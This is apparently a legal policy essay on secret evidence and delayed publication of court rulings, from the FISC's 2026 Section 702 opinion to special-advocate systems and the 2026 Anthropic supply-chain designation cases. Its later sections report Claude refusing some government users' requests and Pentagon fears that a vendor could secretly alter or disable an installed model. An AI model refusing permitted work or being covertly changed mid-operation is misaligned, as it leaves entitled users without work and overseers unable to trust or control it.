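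The public cannot easily get opinions from the FISC itself. The court's rules let a judge ask for an opinion to be published, but in 2020 the Court of Review held that the FISC had no jurisdiction to hear the American Civil Liberties Union's request for access to FISC opinions. The Supreme Court declined to take the case. An outsider who wants an opinion normally has to sue the executive branch under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold properly classified records.

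Even so, the system worked reasonably well in 2025. That February the court refused to approve a certification on drug trafficking, and the government released the opinion on August 19, 180 days later. It released the March opinion, which included an embarrassing passage about the FBI's tool, after 178 days. In its announcement, ODNI said the redactions protected details of targets, techniques and technology. It also said it had checked that nothing was withheld to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment.

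### The opinion of March 17, 2026

The next opinion would have been unusually useful to Congress, because Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. The Justice Department sent the classified text to the intelligence and judiciary committees in April, but most voters and outside experts had only anonymous press accounts. Congress passed a short extension, then had to decide again at the end of the month.

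Wyden tried to force the opinion's release before that vote by proposing a bill to declassify it at once. In his Senate speech on April 30, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, he pointed out that the law already required publication. He settled for a compromise in which Congress extended the program by 45 days, as The Intercept (2026) reported, and the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Mark Warner, agreed to ask the administration to release the opinion within 15 days. Cotton wanted the program renewed without changes, so the request did not come only from the program's critics.

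May 15 passed without a release. In *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, Ron Wyden's office accused the administration of ignoring the committee's leaders. In a letter to other senators on June 3, Wyden (2026) urged them to read a classified letter describing the opinion, which he had left in a secure Senate office. This was about as much as he could lawfully do. Senators could learn what the court had found, but they couldn't explain it to voters or ask an outside expert whether a proposed reform would fix it.

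The administration was slow with other records too. On March 18, the day after the FISC ruling, Boasberg ordered the Justice Department to process records of Section 702 violations for release. He was acting as chief judge of the ordinary federal trial court in Washington. Eddington (2026) wrote in *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* that the FBI missed the deadline while Congress was preparing to vote.

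The statutory deadline to declassify the FISC opinion was September 13, 2026, 180 days after the ruling. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the opinion was still secret almost two weeks later. Responsibility for declassifying it now lay with Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence that summer. In October, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

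Whether it broke the law depends on when the review began. If officials started on the day of the ruling, as the timing of the 2025 releases suggests they had done the year before, the period ended on September 13. If they started on May 1, when the Cotton and Warner letter went out, it ended on October 28. The opinion was overdue on December 5 unless they waited until June 8 or later to start, which was nearly three months after the ruling and past the date by which both leaders of the committee had wanted the opinion published. Such a delay would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to finish "as soon as practicable."

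EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October, got no answer, and sued ODNI in the federal trial court in Washington on November 24. By then the release was 72 days late, counting from the ruling. The government is not known to have explained the delay publicly, or to have issued the summary that the law requires when the director withholds an opinion.

The government may have had innocent reasons for not releasing the 2026 opinion on time. The opinion reportedly concerns software at three agencies, each of which would want to check the text, and the director was new. But officials can black out technical details, as they did in 2025. The 2025 opinion also criticized the FBI, and the government released it on time, when no vote was near. Publishing the 2026 opinion might have affected a vote. This difference is consistent with a political motive but doesn't prove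 one.

### Surveillance after the law lapsed

When Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, a transition rule kept the court's March order in force for the rest of its one-year term, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Communications companies must still help and are still protected from lawsuits when they do. The FISC keeps its power to supervise the program. A company could argue that its duty ended with the statute, but the FISC rejected a similar argument in Yahoo's case in 2008, after the temporary 2007 law expired.

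When the approval runs out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. The court handles only a few hundred individual applications a year, far too few to cover the program's targets, so most of the collection would have to end or move elsewhere. On June 6, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for alternatives and suggested drafting an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Surveillance under an executive order alone would not need the FISC's yearly approval.

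The lapse made the unpublished opinion more important. When EPIC sued, it noted that the court's March order was now the only legal document allowing the program to continue. In late 2026 Congress was again under pressure to restore the statute before its session ended, but the public still could not read what the judge had found wrong with the program.

### Publishing rulings about AI

The 2015 duty to publish left the final step of publication to the executive branch, the party the court had criticized. Most of the time this did little harm, and in 2025 two awkward opinions came out on schedule. The arrangement failed in 2026, when the opinion could have influenced a decision by Congress. An AI agency would face a similar temptation not to publish if, for example, a judge found that its testers had used the wrong scoring rule while legislators were debating the agency's powers.

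A law on AI rulings could avoid the weakest part of the 2015 duty by setting a deadline for publication that runs from the date of the ruling. It could also make publication automatic, with the court releasing the opinion on the deadline except for any passage that the agency had persuaded a judge would cause harm. An agency could then no longer keep the whole opinion secret by doing nothing. The judge could make this easier by putting the legal reasoning and the secret facts in separate parts. The FISC's 2013 reply to the senators suggests that this would be difficult in some cases, but it should be easier for a judge who plans for it while writing than for an official who censors the text afterward.

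The developer would have its own reasons to object. If a judge found that an agency had cleared a model on faulty evidence, the agency would want to avoid embarrassment and the developer would want to protect its sales, so they might agree that most of the opinion was a trade secret. Both might also prefer a narrow definition of a "test," since the rules on records and audits would not cover anything outside that definition, as with the FBI's filters.

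## How other courts handle evidence one side may not see

The FISC usually hears no opponent. Other courts have decided cases in which the opponent was present, with a lawyer, but could not read part of the evidence. Britain, Canada and the United States have tried several procedures for such cases, which differ mainly in who may challenge the secret evidence and how much that person knows about it and the facts behind it.

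### Britain's special advocates

For many years, a British minister who wanted to protect secret documents in a lawsuit could only ask the judge to exclude them, and then neither side could use them. The government complained that this forced it to settle claims it might have defeated. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not admit secret evidence in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament let them. Parliament allowed it in the Justice and Security Act 2013, which extended to the higher civil courts a "closed material procedure" already used in immigration and terrorism cases. Under this procedure, the judge can base the decision on evidence that one side never sees.

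Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office*, describes the role of special advocates. The excluded party chooses one from a list of security-cleared barristers, and the Attorney General appoints them. The party and the advocate can talk freely until the advocate reads the secret evidence. After that, the party's lawyers can still send messages, but the advocate generally needs the court's permission to reply. In private hearings, the advocate first argues that the government should disclose more, then challenges the evidence that stays secret. Unlike the outside lawyers on the FISC's panel, who advise the judge, a special advocate acts in the excluded party's interests, though the party is not a client and gives no instructions.

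The obvious weakness is that the advocate can no longer ask the suspect about the accusation after learning what it is. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed this in 2009 in *AF (No. 3)*, a case about terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted where they could go and whom they could meet. The judges held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, even if telling him damages national security. Lawyers call this minimum the gist, and if the government refuses to disclose it, it cannot rely on that allegation. A suspect who is told that he visited a training camp in a certain month can reply that he was in the hospital, but he can do little more than deny a general claim that he is an extremist.

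The rule applies to detention and asset freezes but not, for example, to employment vetting. Tan (2026), in *Policing Disclosure*, describes a recent case where it did not apply. Police at a port had seized and copied the phone of a solicitor named Ansari, who had acted for Hamas, and he wanted to know why. Martin Chamberlain, the High Court judge who also wrote the *Al-Libi* judgment, ruled that Ansari was not entitled to the gist, partly because the seizure imposed no obligations on him. He also refused to create a halfway standard, reasoning that someone who learns less than the minimum still cannot mount an effective challenge, so the disclosure would damage national security for nothing. This is logical, but much then depends on which cases qualify, and critics have called the courts inconsistent about that.

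The gist rule can apply to companies. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied it to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from British financial markets. The bank won in the Supreme Court in 2013. The justices had held a closed session to consider a secret judgment from a lower court, and afterward said it had made no difference to their decision. An AI developer whose product the government had banned would have a good argument for the same treatment as the bank.

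### What the British record shows

Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, carried out the review of the 2013 act that Parliament required. In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), he concluded that the procedure had let courts try cases they otherwise could not have, and that both sides had benefited. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, for instance, won a challenge in the Court of Appeal over licenses to export military equipment to Saudi Arabia. Without the secret evidence, the judges would have presumed that ministers had acted properly, and the campaigners would probably have lost.

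The government had wanted the act largely so that it could defend damages claims, but Ouseley's list of cases did not include one that it had defended to a trial. Special advocates saw this as proof that the act had failed. Ouseley called that an oversimplification, since the settlements were confidential and nobody could know what would have happened without the procedure. He did notice that settlements tended to come after the arguments over disclosure had ended but before the government had to hand anything over. This suggests that the special advocates had some effect, because the government settled once it knew what it might have to reveal.

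The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) gives more recent figures. In the year to June 2025, courts received 13 applications to use the procedure. They allowed it 16 times, including in cases from earlier years, and never revoked permission. Judges issued five secret and six public final rulings on the substance of cases, with some cases producing one of each. The figures do not show how often a special advocate persuaded a judge to disclose something or changed the result.

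They do show how slow the procedure can be. Two companies on the list were fighting orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or unwind business deals. LetterOne, an investment firm, lost in the High Court in November 2024, 19 months after the government asked for closed hearings. It appealed. The chipmaker Nexperia was still waiting for a ruling after 28 months. In a Northern Irish case about wrongful arrest, the police applied for closed hearings in January 2016 and the claimants lost in April 2025. Not all of that time was due to secrecy, but Ouseley agreed that the procedure made litigation considerably longer, and an AI model could be obsolete before such a case ended.

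### The advocates' own complaints

Most of what outsiders know about how well special advocates can do their job comes from the advocates themselves. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced a submission to Ouseley from 33 of them, who together had worked on every case under the 2013 act. The advocates have an interest in better pay and support, but they are the only people outside the government and the courts who have seen the closed hearings.

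Ouseley agreed with many of the special advocates' practical complaints. They lacked trained support staff, especially in Northern Ireland, and had no searchable database of earlier secret judgments. Government lawyers could sometimes find a useful precedent in their own files or memories that a special advocate could not have known about. Little changed, and 25 special advocates told the Attorney General on April 15, 2024, that they could not in good conscience take new cases. They were most of those practicing in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), and their pay rates dated from 2001.

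In its response, published in May, the UK Government defended the procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security. It accepted some of Ouseley's recommendations but rejected his proposal to let special advocates take part in settlement talks, as the Law Gazette reported. The refusal was significant because the damages cases were ending in settlements. A claimant deciding whether to accept an offer cannot judge the strength of the secret evidence, and the special advocate, the only person on the claimant's side who can, is excluded from the talks.

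A more alarming problem arose in January 2026. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantánamo prisoner who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. She used secret files she still had from a similar case to argue that the government was not searching widely enough for evidence, and in December 2025 Chamberlain ruled in her favor. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had already asked for the old files, and after the ruling its lawyers became insistent. On January 20, government staff went to her chambers while she was out, searched her safe, took the files and deleted the copies on her secure laptop. One of the staff belonged to the legal team on the other side of the case. Intelligence lawyers had also discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or her professional regulator.

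Chamberlain found five failings in how officials had behaved, and no basis for suggesting that Toney had done anything wrong. He cleared the government of the worst charges, finding that the entry was lawful because staff at her chambers had let the visitors in, and accepting that MI6 sincerely believed she was not allowed to reuse the files. The government had sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags and returned them after a hearing in February, and the head of its legal service apologized for a "collective failure." Even so, the agency treated the matter as urgent because she was using the files effectively. An advocate is less independent when she relies on the opposing side for documents, storage and a security clearance.

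Chamberlain also held that a special advocate needs permission from the court or the government to use secret documents from one case in another. The same rule applies to ordinary lawyers and is probably right. But working on many cases is one of the main ways an advocate could become as expert as the agency, for example by noticing that it had made the same testing error in two AI cases.

### Canada with and without advocates

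Canada adopted special advocates in response to a Supreme Court ruling. Ministers can sign a "security certificate" to detain and deport a noncitizen, and a judge then decides whether the certificate is reasonable. Until 2008, the judge heard the secret evidence from the government alone. In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional because the person could neither know the case against them nor have anyone else test it, and it gave Parliament a year to change the law. Special advocates now read the secret evidence and cross-examine the government's witnesses. Once they have read the evidence, they need the judge's permission to discuss the case with anyone else.

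Ministers signed new certificates against five men under the new law. Judges found two of these unreasonable and upheld two. The fifth, against Adil Charkaoui, collapsed in 2009 after the government withdrew evidence that it did not want to disclose. Judges who had heard only the government had earlier upheld certificates against four of the five men, including both men whose new certificates were found unreasonable. This is some of the best evidence that having someone argue against the government changes results, but there were only five cases, and the intelligence was older by the time of the second hearings.

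In Canadian hearings on surveillance warrants, as at the FISC, a judge normally hears only the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and government lawyers. The judge can appoint an outside adviser, but special advocates have no regular place. While questioning a witness in 2018, Justice Simon Noël asked whether payments the service had made to someone involved in terrorism were legal. The government's lawyer had not known of the criminal law against financing terrorists when he prepared the application. In 2020 the Federal Court ruled that the service had breached its duty of candor by not telling the judges that it was relying on information that probably came from illegal activities. Global News reported that the service had continued these operations after government lawyers warned that it had no immunity from prosecution.

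An appeal changed part of this finding. *In the Matter of Islamist Terrorism* (de Montigny and Mactavish, 2021) held that the service had not breached its duty in the application under appeal, because it had filed that application specifically to correct the earlier omissions. But the judges had no doubt that the service and its lawyers had breached the duty in three other applications, as the government conceded.

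One of the three arose in *In the Matter of Islamist Terrorism* (Kane 2021). On January 30, 2017, shortly before a judge issued the first warrants, an internal note described an informant's activities as high risk. Neither the lawyers who sought the warrants nor the officers who swore to the facts knew about the note. The court did not receive the note until 2020, more than ten months after it had finished special hearings on this problem. A special advocate could have asked for the service's reviews of its informants, but only someone who suspected a problem would have thought to ask.

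### Giving the party's own lawyer a clearance

American courts have more often let a party's own lawyer read secret evidence. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, their lawyers obtained clearances and read classified evidence at a secure office near Washington. Unlike a British special advocate, such a lawyer has the prisoner as a client and can keep talking to him after reading the evidence. The lawyer may not reveal classified evidence to him without permission, but can ask him about a whole year in the hope that he mentions the week that matters. The government could still ask the judge to keep its most sensitive material from the lawyers.

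Researchers at Seton Hall University's law school found that prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases. In July 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington criticized a trial judge for weighing each piece of the government's evidence separately instead of as a whole, and prisoners won only one of the next 12 cases. Their lawyers had the same access to evidence as before. The later cases may have been weaker, but the size of the drop suggests that access helps prisoners little when judges must give the government's evidence the benefit of the doubt.

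Companies can use the same method in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the federal government. Under the court's *Guidelines for Cases Involving Classified Information* (2021), the judge appoints a neutral security officer from the Justice Department, who arranges an FBI background check for any lawyer without a clearance. The agency that owns the information is then consulted on whether the lawyer needs to know it. Approved lawyers can read the documents only in secure places. The method's weakness is that the agency with a say over access may also be the company's opponent. There seems to be no public count of how often agencies refuse access.

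Trade secrets are much easier to share with the other side. When a company challenges the award of a federal contract, the court's standard protective order lets the company's lawyers and experts read a competitor's confidential bid if they take no part in competitive decisions for any company that could profit from it. They need no security clearance, and the agency cannot veto their access. The company itself still cannot see the competitor's secrets, but its experts' access is usually enough to find a technical mistake. The guidelines treat security clearance and access under the protective order as entirely separate, so a lawyer may need both to read one document.

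### Replacing the secret with a summary

A defendant in a spy case can threaten to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges, a tactic known as graymail. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with this while protecting the defendant's right to a fair trial. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) explains that the government can replace a classified document with a summary or a formal admission of the facts the document would prove. At trial, the judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense." Courts have required summaries to be neutral.

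If the substitute is not good enough, the Attorney General can refuse to disclose the original. The judge must then normally dismiss the charges, but can instead dismiss only particular counts or decide a disputed issue against the government. Because the government bears the consequences of insisting on secrecy, it has to decide whether keeping the secret is worth losing the case.

The act has two limits that matter for AI. First, when the government hands over its evidence, it can ask the judge in private to approve a summary, so the defense may never get to compare the summary with the original. Second, the act covers only criminal cases. In civil cases, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes the evidence completely and sometimes ends the lawsuit. Kwoka would extend to those cases the idea of making the government bear the consequences of secrecy. If someone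 suing the government had made a plausible initial case but secrecy prevented a full hearing, the court could treat some of the disputed facts as proven against the government.

### When the government's case against a company is secret

Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Neither the committee nor the president told the company what evidence the decision was based on. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that this violated the company's right to due process. The government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified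 evidence and let it respond.

The judges also said that Ralls had no right to the classified evidence. The company won access only to the unclassified evidence, which may have been the less important part of the file, and the two sides settled in 2015 before a court could decide whether that access was enough. The case gives companies a useful minimum, but agencies can still withhold evidence by classifying it. *Secrets and Security* (Koppuzha, 2017) points out that this gives agencies an incentive to classify more.

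She contrasts it with a 2012 ruling of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which went further in favor of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, a charity the Treasury had designated as a supporter of terrorism. The court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance read the classified evidence. But it let the designation stand because it decided that these failures had not affected the result. A court risks error when it decides that a party who has not seen the evidence could have said nothing useful about it. Congress can also settle by statute whether evidence may be kept secret. The procurement law behind one of the AI disputes of 2026, for example, allows the government to file part of its record in secret.

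The TikTok litigation, a much bigger case, also raised the question of secret evidence. An April 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. When the companies challenged the law, the government filed statements from national security officials with passages blacked out, and offered the complete versions to the judges alone. TikTok could dispute only the parts it could read. For instance, it argued that the government was wrong about where the app's recommendation system ran, which TikTok said was on American servers operated by Oracle.

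The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024 and said it relied only on the public record. The Supreme Court upheld it on January 17, 2025, and said its analysis did not refer to the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this because he thought secret evidence in court raised "obvious constitutional concerns."

The judges in the TikTok case set the classified evidence aside, but they gave weight to Congress's assessment of the danger, and members of Congress had received classified briefings before they voted. TikTok therefore lost partly because of a judgment by people who had seen evidence it had not. The case also concerned a law passed by Congress, which courts can uphold on the basis of plausible public reasons. A court reviewing an agency's ban on one AI model would instead normally have to decide whether the agency's own record supported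 the ban. If the important evidence were classified, the court could not set it aside and still uphold the ban.

### Which method suits which secret

| Method | Who challenges the evidence | What that person knows | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| British special advocate | Barrister acting in the party's interests | The secret file, but little of the party's response beyond the gist | Wins for both sides and many settlements, but no success rate |
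| Canadian special advocate | Much the same | Much the same | Three of five certificates failed |
| Cleared counsel at Guantánamo | The prisoner's own lawyer | Most of the file, plus answers to indirect questions | Prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases and one of the next 12 |
| Summary in a criminal case | The defendant and the defense lawyer | All the defendant's own facts, but only a summary of the secret | Dismissal is possible if no summary is fair |
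| Lawyers-only protective order | Outside lawyers and experts | The trade secret and the technical background | Routine use, with no overall count |
| Disclosure under *Ralls* | The company | All its own facts, but only the unclassified case | Settled |

In a dispute over a developer's own model, trade secrets should hardly be an obstacle, because the developer already knows them. Protective orders can cover other parties, such as a competitor that challenges the decision or a public interest group whose experts want to examine the test results. An agency's notes on a different developer's model would also need a protective order, because they contain a competitor's secrets.

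Classified information is harder to handle, and no single method works for all of it. The developer should first get the gist, in enough detail for its engineers to respond. If the agency says that a model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, the engineers need to know how many times the testers tried, how they scored the answers, and which safeguards were on. The agency could often disclose these facts without revealing the test questions. Criminal trials offer a good standard here, which is that a summary must leave the other side with substantially the same ability to respond. A summary that omits the test conditions does not meet it.

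The developer's own cleared lawyer should normally read the rest. That lawyer can learn the technology from the people who built it and go back to them with general questions, which a British special advocate usually cannot do. Clearing one of the developer's engineers would help even more, since a lawyer reading a test log may not notice that the testers used an outdated version of the model. A special advocate makes more sense for the small amount of material that the agency cannot safely show to anyone connected with the company, such as the name of an informant on its staff. Someone outside the agency would have to pay, support and supply that advocate, or the problems Toney encountered could recur.

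If the agency still refuses to disclose evidence the judge considers necessary for a fair answer, it should have to do without that evidence or concede the point, much as British ministers and American prosecutors must. In a wiretap case, this could mean that a spy goes unwatched. But an agency that wants to block an AI model can often rerun the test with questions it is willing to show instead.

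## How secret evidence and secret procedures figured in the AI disputes of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, from its supply chain. One of the two laws it used lets the government show judges evidence that it withholds from the company. The case is therefore the closest American courts have come to reviewing a secret decision about AI. A Commerce Department letter on exports and an executive order on AI testing raised similar problems the same year, in areas where courts have much less power.

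### From contract dispute to designation

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

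The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful missions its software could serve. The America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This concern is serious because a commander whose software refuses a task in the middle of an operation has a problem whatever the supplier's motives.

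On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation on social media, adding that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The written justification came later, on March 2, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, produced a four-page memo on the risk. The formal designations are dated March 3.

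Hegseth based the designations on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010 and covers suppliers to national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of a 2018 law on supply chain security and covers information technology more broadly. Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. It challenged the section 3252 designation in a San Francisco trial court and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

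Before using section 4713, an agency head normally has to get a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, notify the company, and give it 30 days to reply. The agency head must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth relied on an exception that allows the notice and reply to be delayed when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that, to the company's knowledge, the government had never before imposed a section 4713 designation.

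### What section 1327 lets the company see

Another part of the 2018 law, section 1327 of Title 41 (Public Contracts) of the U.S. Code, governs challenges to these exclusions. Subsection (a) bars an excluded company from seeking review in any court or before any review board. The main exception, in subsection (b), gives the company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. There is no trial, and only the Supreme Court can review the result.

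The grounds for overturning an exclusion are mostly the usual ones for agency decisions. The company can argue that it was arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's powers or made without the required procedure. It can also argue that the decision lacks substantial support "in the administrative record taken as a whole or in classified information" given to the court. This seems to mean that support in either is enough, so the government could win on secret evidence alone. Whether the Constitution allows that is unsettled. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit considered similar rules in the case of an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had listed as terrorist, and noted that it had never had to decide the question.

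The government must file the information on which the official relied. The company receives the unclassified part, with protections for trade secrets. Five kinds of information go only to the judges, ex parte and in camera:

- classified information;
- "sensitive security information," a category defined in transportation rules;
- privileged law enforcement information;
- information from surveillance under FISA;
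- information that any other law privileges or protects.

The last category could be very large in an AI case. If a reporting law protects a rival developer's account of an incident, the judges might read it without the excluded company seeing it, even though nothing in it is classified.

The item on FISA also sets aside several provisions that apply in other proceedings, including requirements that the government tell people it will use surveillance evidence against them and let them try to suppress it. An AI developer could therefore lose its contracts because of a wiretap it never learned about.

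Under the statute, the judges must keep all this material under seal, and in "no event shall such information be released to the petitioner" or to the public. When the case ends, the court must return the record and every copy to the government. Anyone who later wanted to check the ruling against the evidence, as inspectors did with the FBI's wiretap applications, would have to ask the government for the file. The government also keeps any other privilege it could normally claim.

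Section 1327 does not mention cleared counsel, special advocates, an amicus or an unclassified summary of the secret material. It offers less than the FISC, whose judges have had a panel of cleared outside lawyers since 2015. The appeals judges might argue that they could still appoint an amicus, because an amicus helps the court and does not belong to either side. The company's own lawyers would have a weaker claim, since showing them the file comes close to releasing it to the petitioner. But Anthropic already held Top Secret clearances, which the Pentagon's security agency had granted after an 18-month review, so finding cleared people to read a secret file would probably have been easier for it than for most companies.

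### Did the judges receive secret evidence?

In San Francisco they did not. The government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket.

The public docket in Washington does not settle whether the judges saw secret evidence. The government filed an index to its record on April 23. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the docket entries through late August, and none is labeled classified, sealed or ex parte. This is some evidence that the judges saw nothing secret, but a public entry may not describe everything in a filing. Both designations came out of the same negotiations and have the same date, so it would be a little surprising if the government had secret evidence for one and none for the other.

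The D.C. Circuit's main reasons concern restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude and disagreements that both sides knew about, so they do not require secret evidence either.

### The ruling in Washington

On April 8, the three appeals judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. Anthropic gave a larger estimate of the harm, telling the San Francisco court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took full effect.

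At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box." The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, described the Pentagon's action as "spectacular overreach," Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

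On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government. Katsas wrote the opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Henderson dissented. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a risk the statute covered. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over its use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

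The majority rejected the due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, and then given the company a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not to punish the company for supporting AI regulation.

The due-process reasoning is weakest on the order of events. The exclusion took effect at once, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. The company did not receive the written determination until March 19, ten days after it had sued. Anthropic argued that no emergency justified this. The Pentagon had known about the restrictions for more than a year, planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and was still negotiating.

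The government's best answer is that replacing software in military systems takes months, so the work may need to start immediately if officials no longer trust the supplier. That could explain why the Pentagon did not want to wait 30 days, but not why officials could not have given Anthropic the reasons and a few days to reply, especially since Hegseth had threatened the designation a week before he made it.

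The ruling may not be final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending in November. That month, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

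### The ruling in San Francisco

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin had blocked the other designation, the president's order and Hegseth's announcement. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252.

The two rulings differ partly because the statutes do. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 covers the same kind of risk from "any person." Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael had assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to Congress also lacked the discussion of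 less intrusive measures that the law requires.

The judges also disagreed about what the facts meant. One episode the government cited in San Francisco was Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, but the company's chief executive had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The majority in Washington thought that refusals and a dispute of this kind gave the Pentagon good reason to worry.

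They also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody fully understands how AI models work. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the only remaining reason was the Pentagon's distrust of a company that had criticized it. But trust in the seller matters more when a product is hard to inspect. That is the government's strongest argument, though it would also let an agency exclude nearly any AI developer it disliked.

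| | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from 2018 | 10 U.S.C. 3252, from 2010 |
| Who may pose the risk | Any person | An adversary |
| Secret evidence | Allowed, but none visible on the docket | None, since the whole record was public |
| Notice after the decision | Enough | Too late |
| Anthropic's public criticism | Not the reason for the exclusion | A main reason for the designation |
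| Result | Exclusion upheld, rehearing requested | Designation unlawful |

Lin's due-process reasoning relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a "Chinese military company." The court held that the Pentagon should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond, because officials had not established a particular need for haste. Lin saw no principled difference between that label and Anthropic's. Five weeks later the D.C. Circuit accepted after-the-fact notice for Anthropic. The emergency exception in section 4713 may account for the difference, but it is still awkward that the court gave a Chinese company, and not an American one, the right to respond before the Pentagon acted.

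### An error that the company corrected

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." Anthropic's technical staff said in sworn statements that this was impossible, because once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot reach it, alter it, shut it off or see how the military is using it. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

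On March 17, Michael told the San Francisco court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was saying that access to installed models was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). It now feared that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

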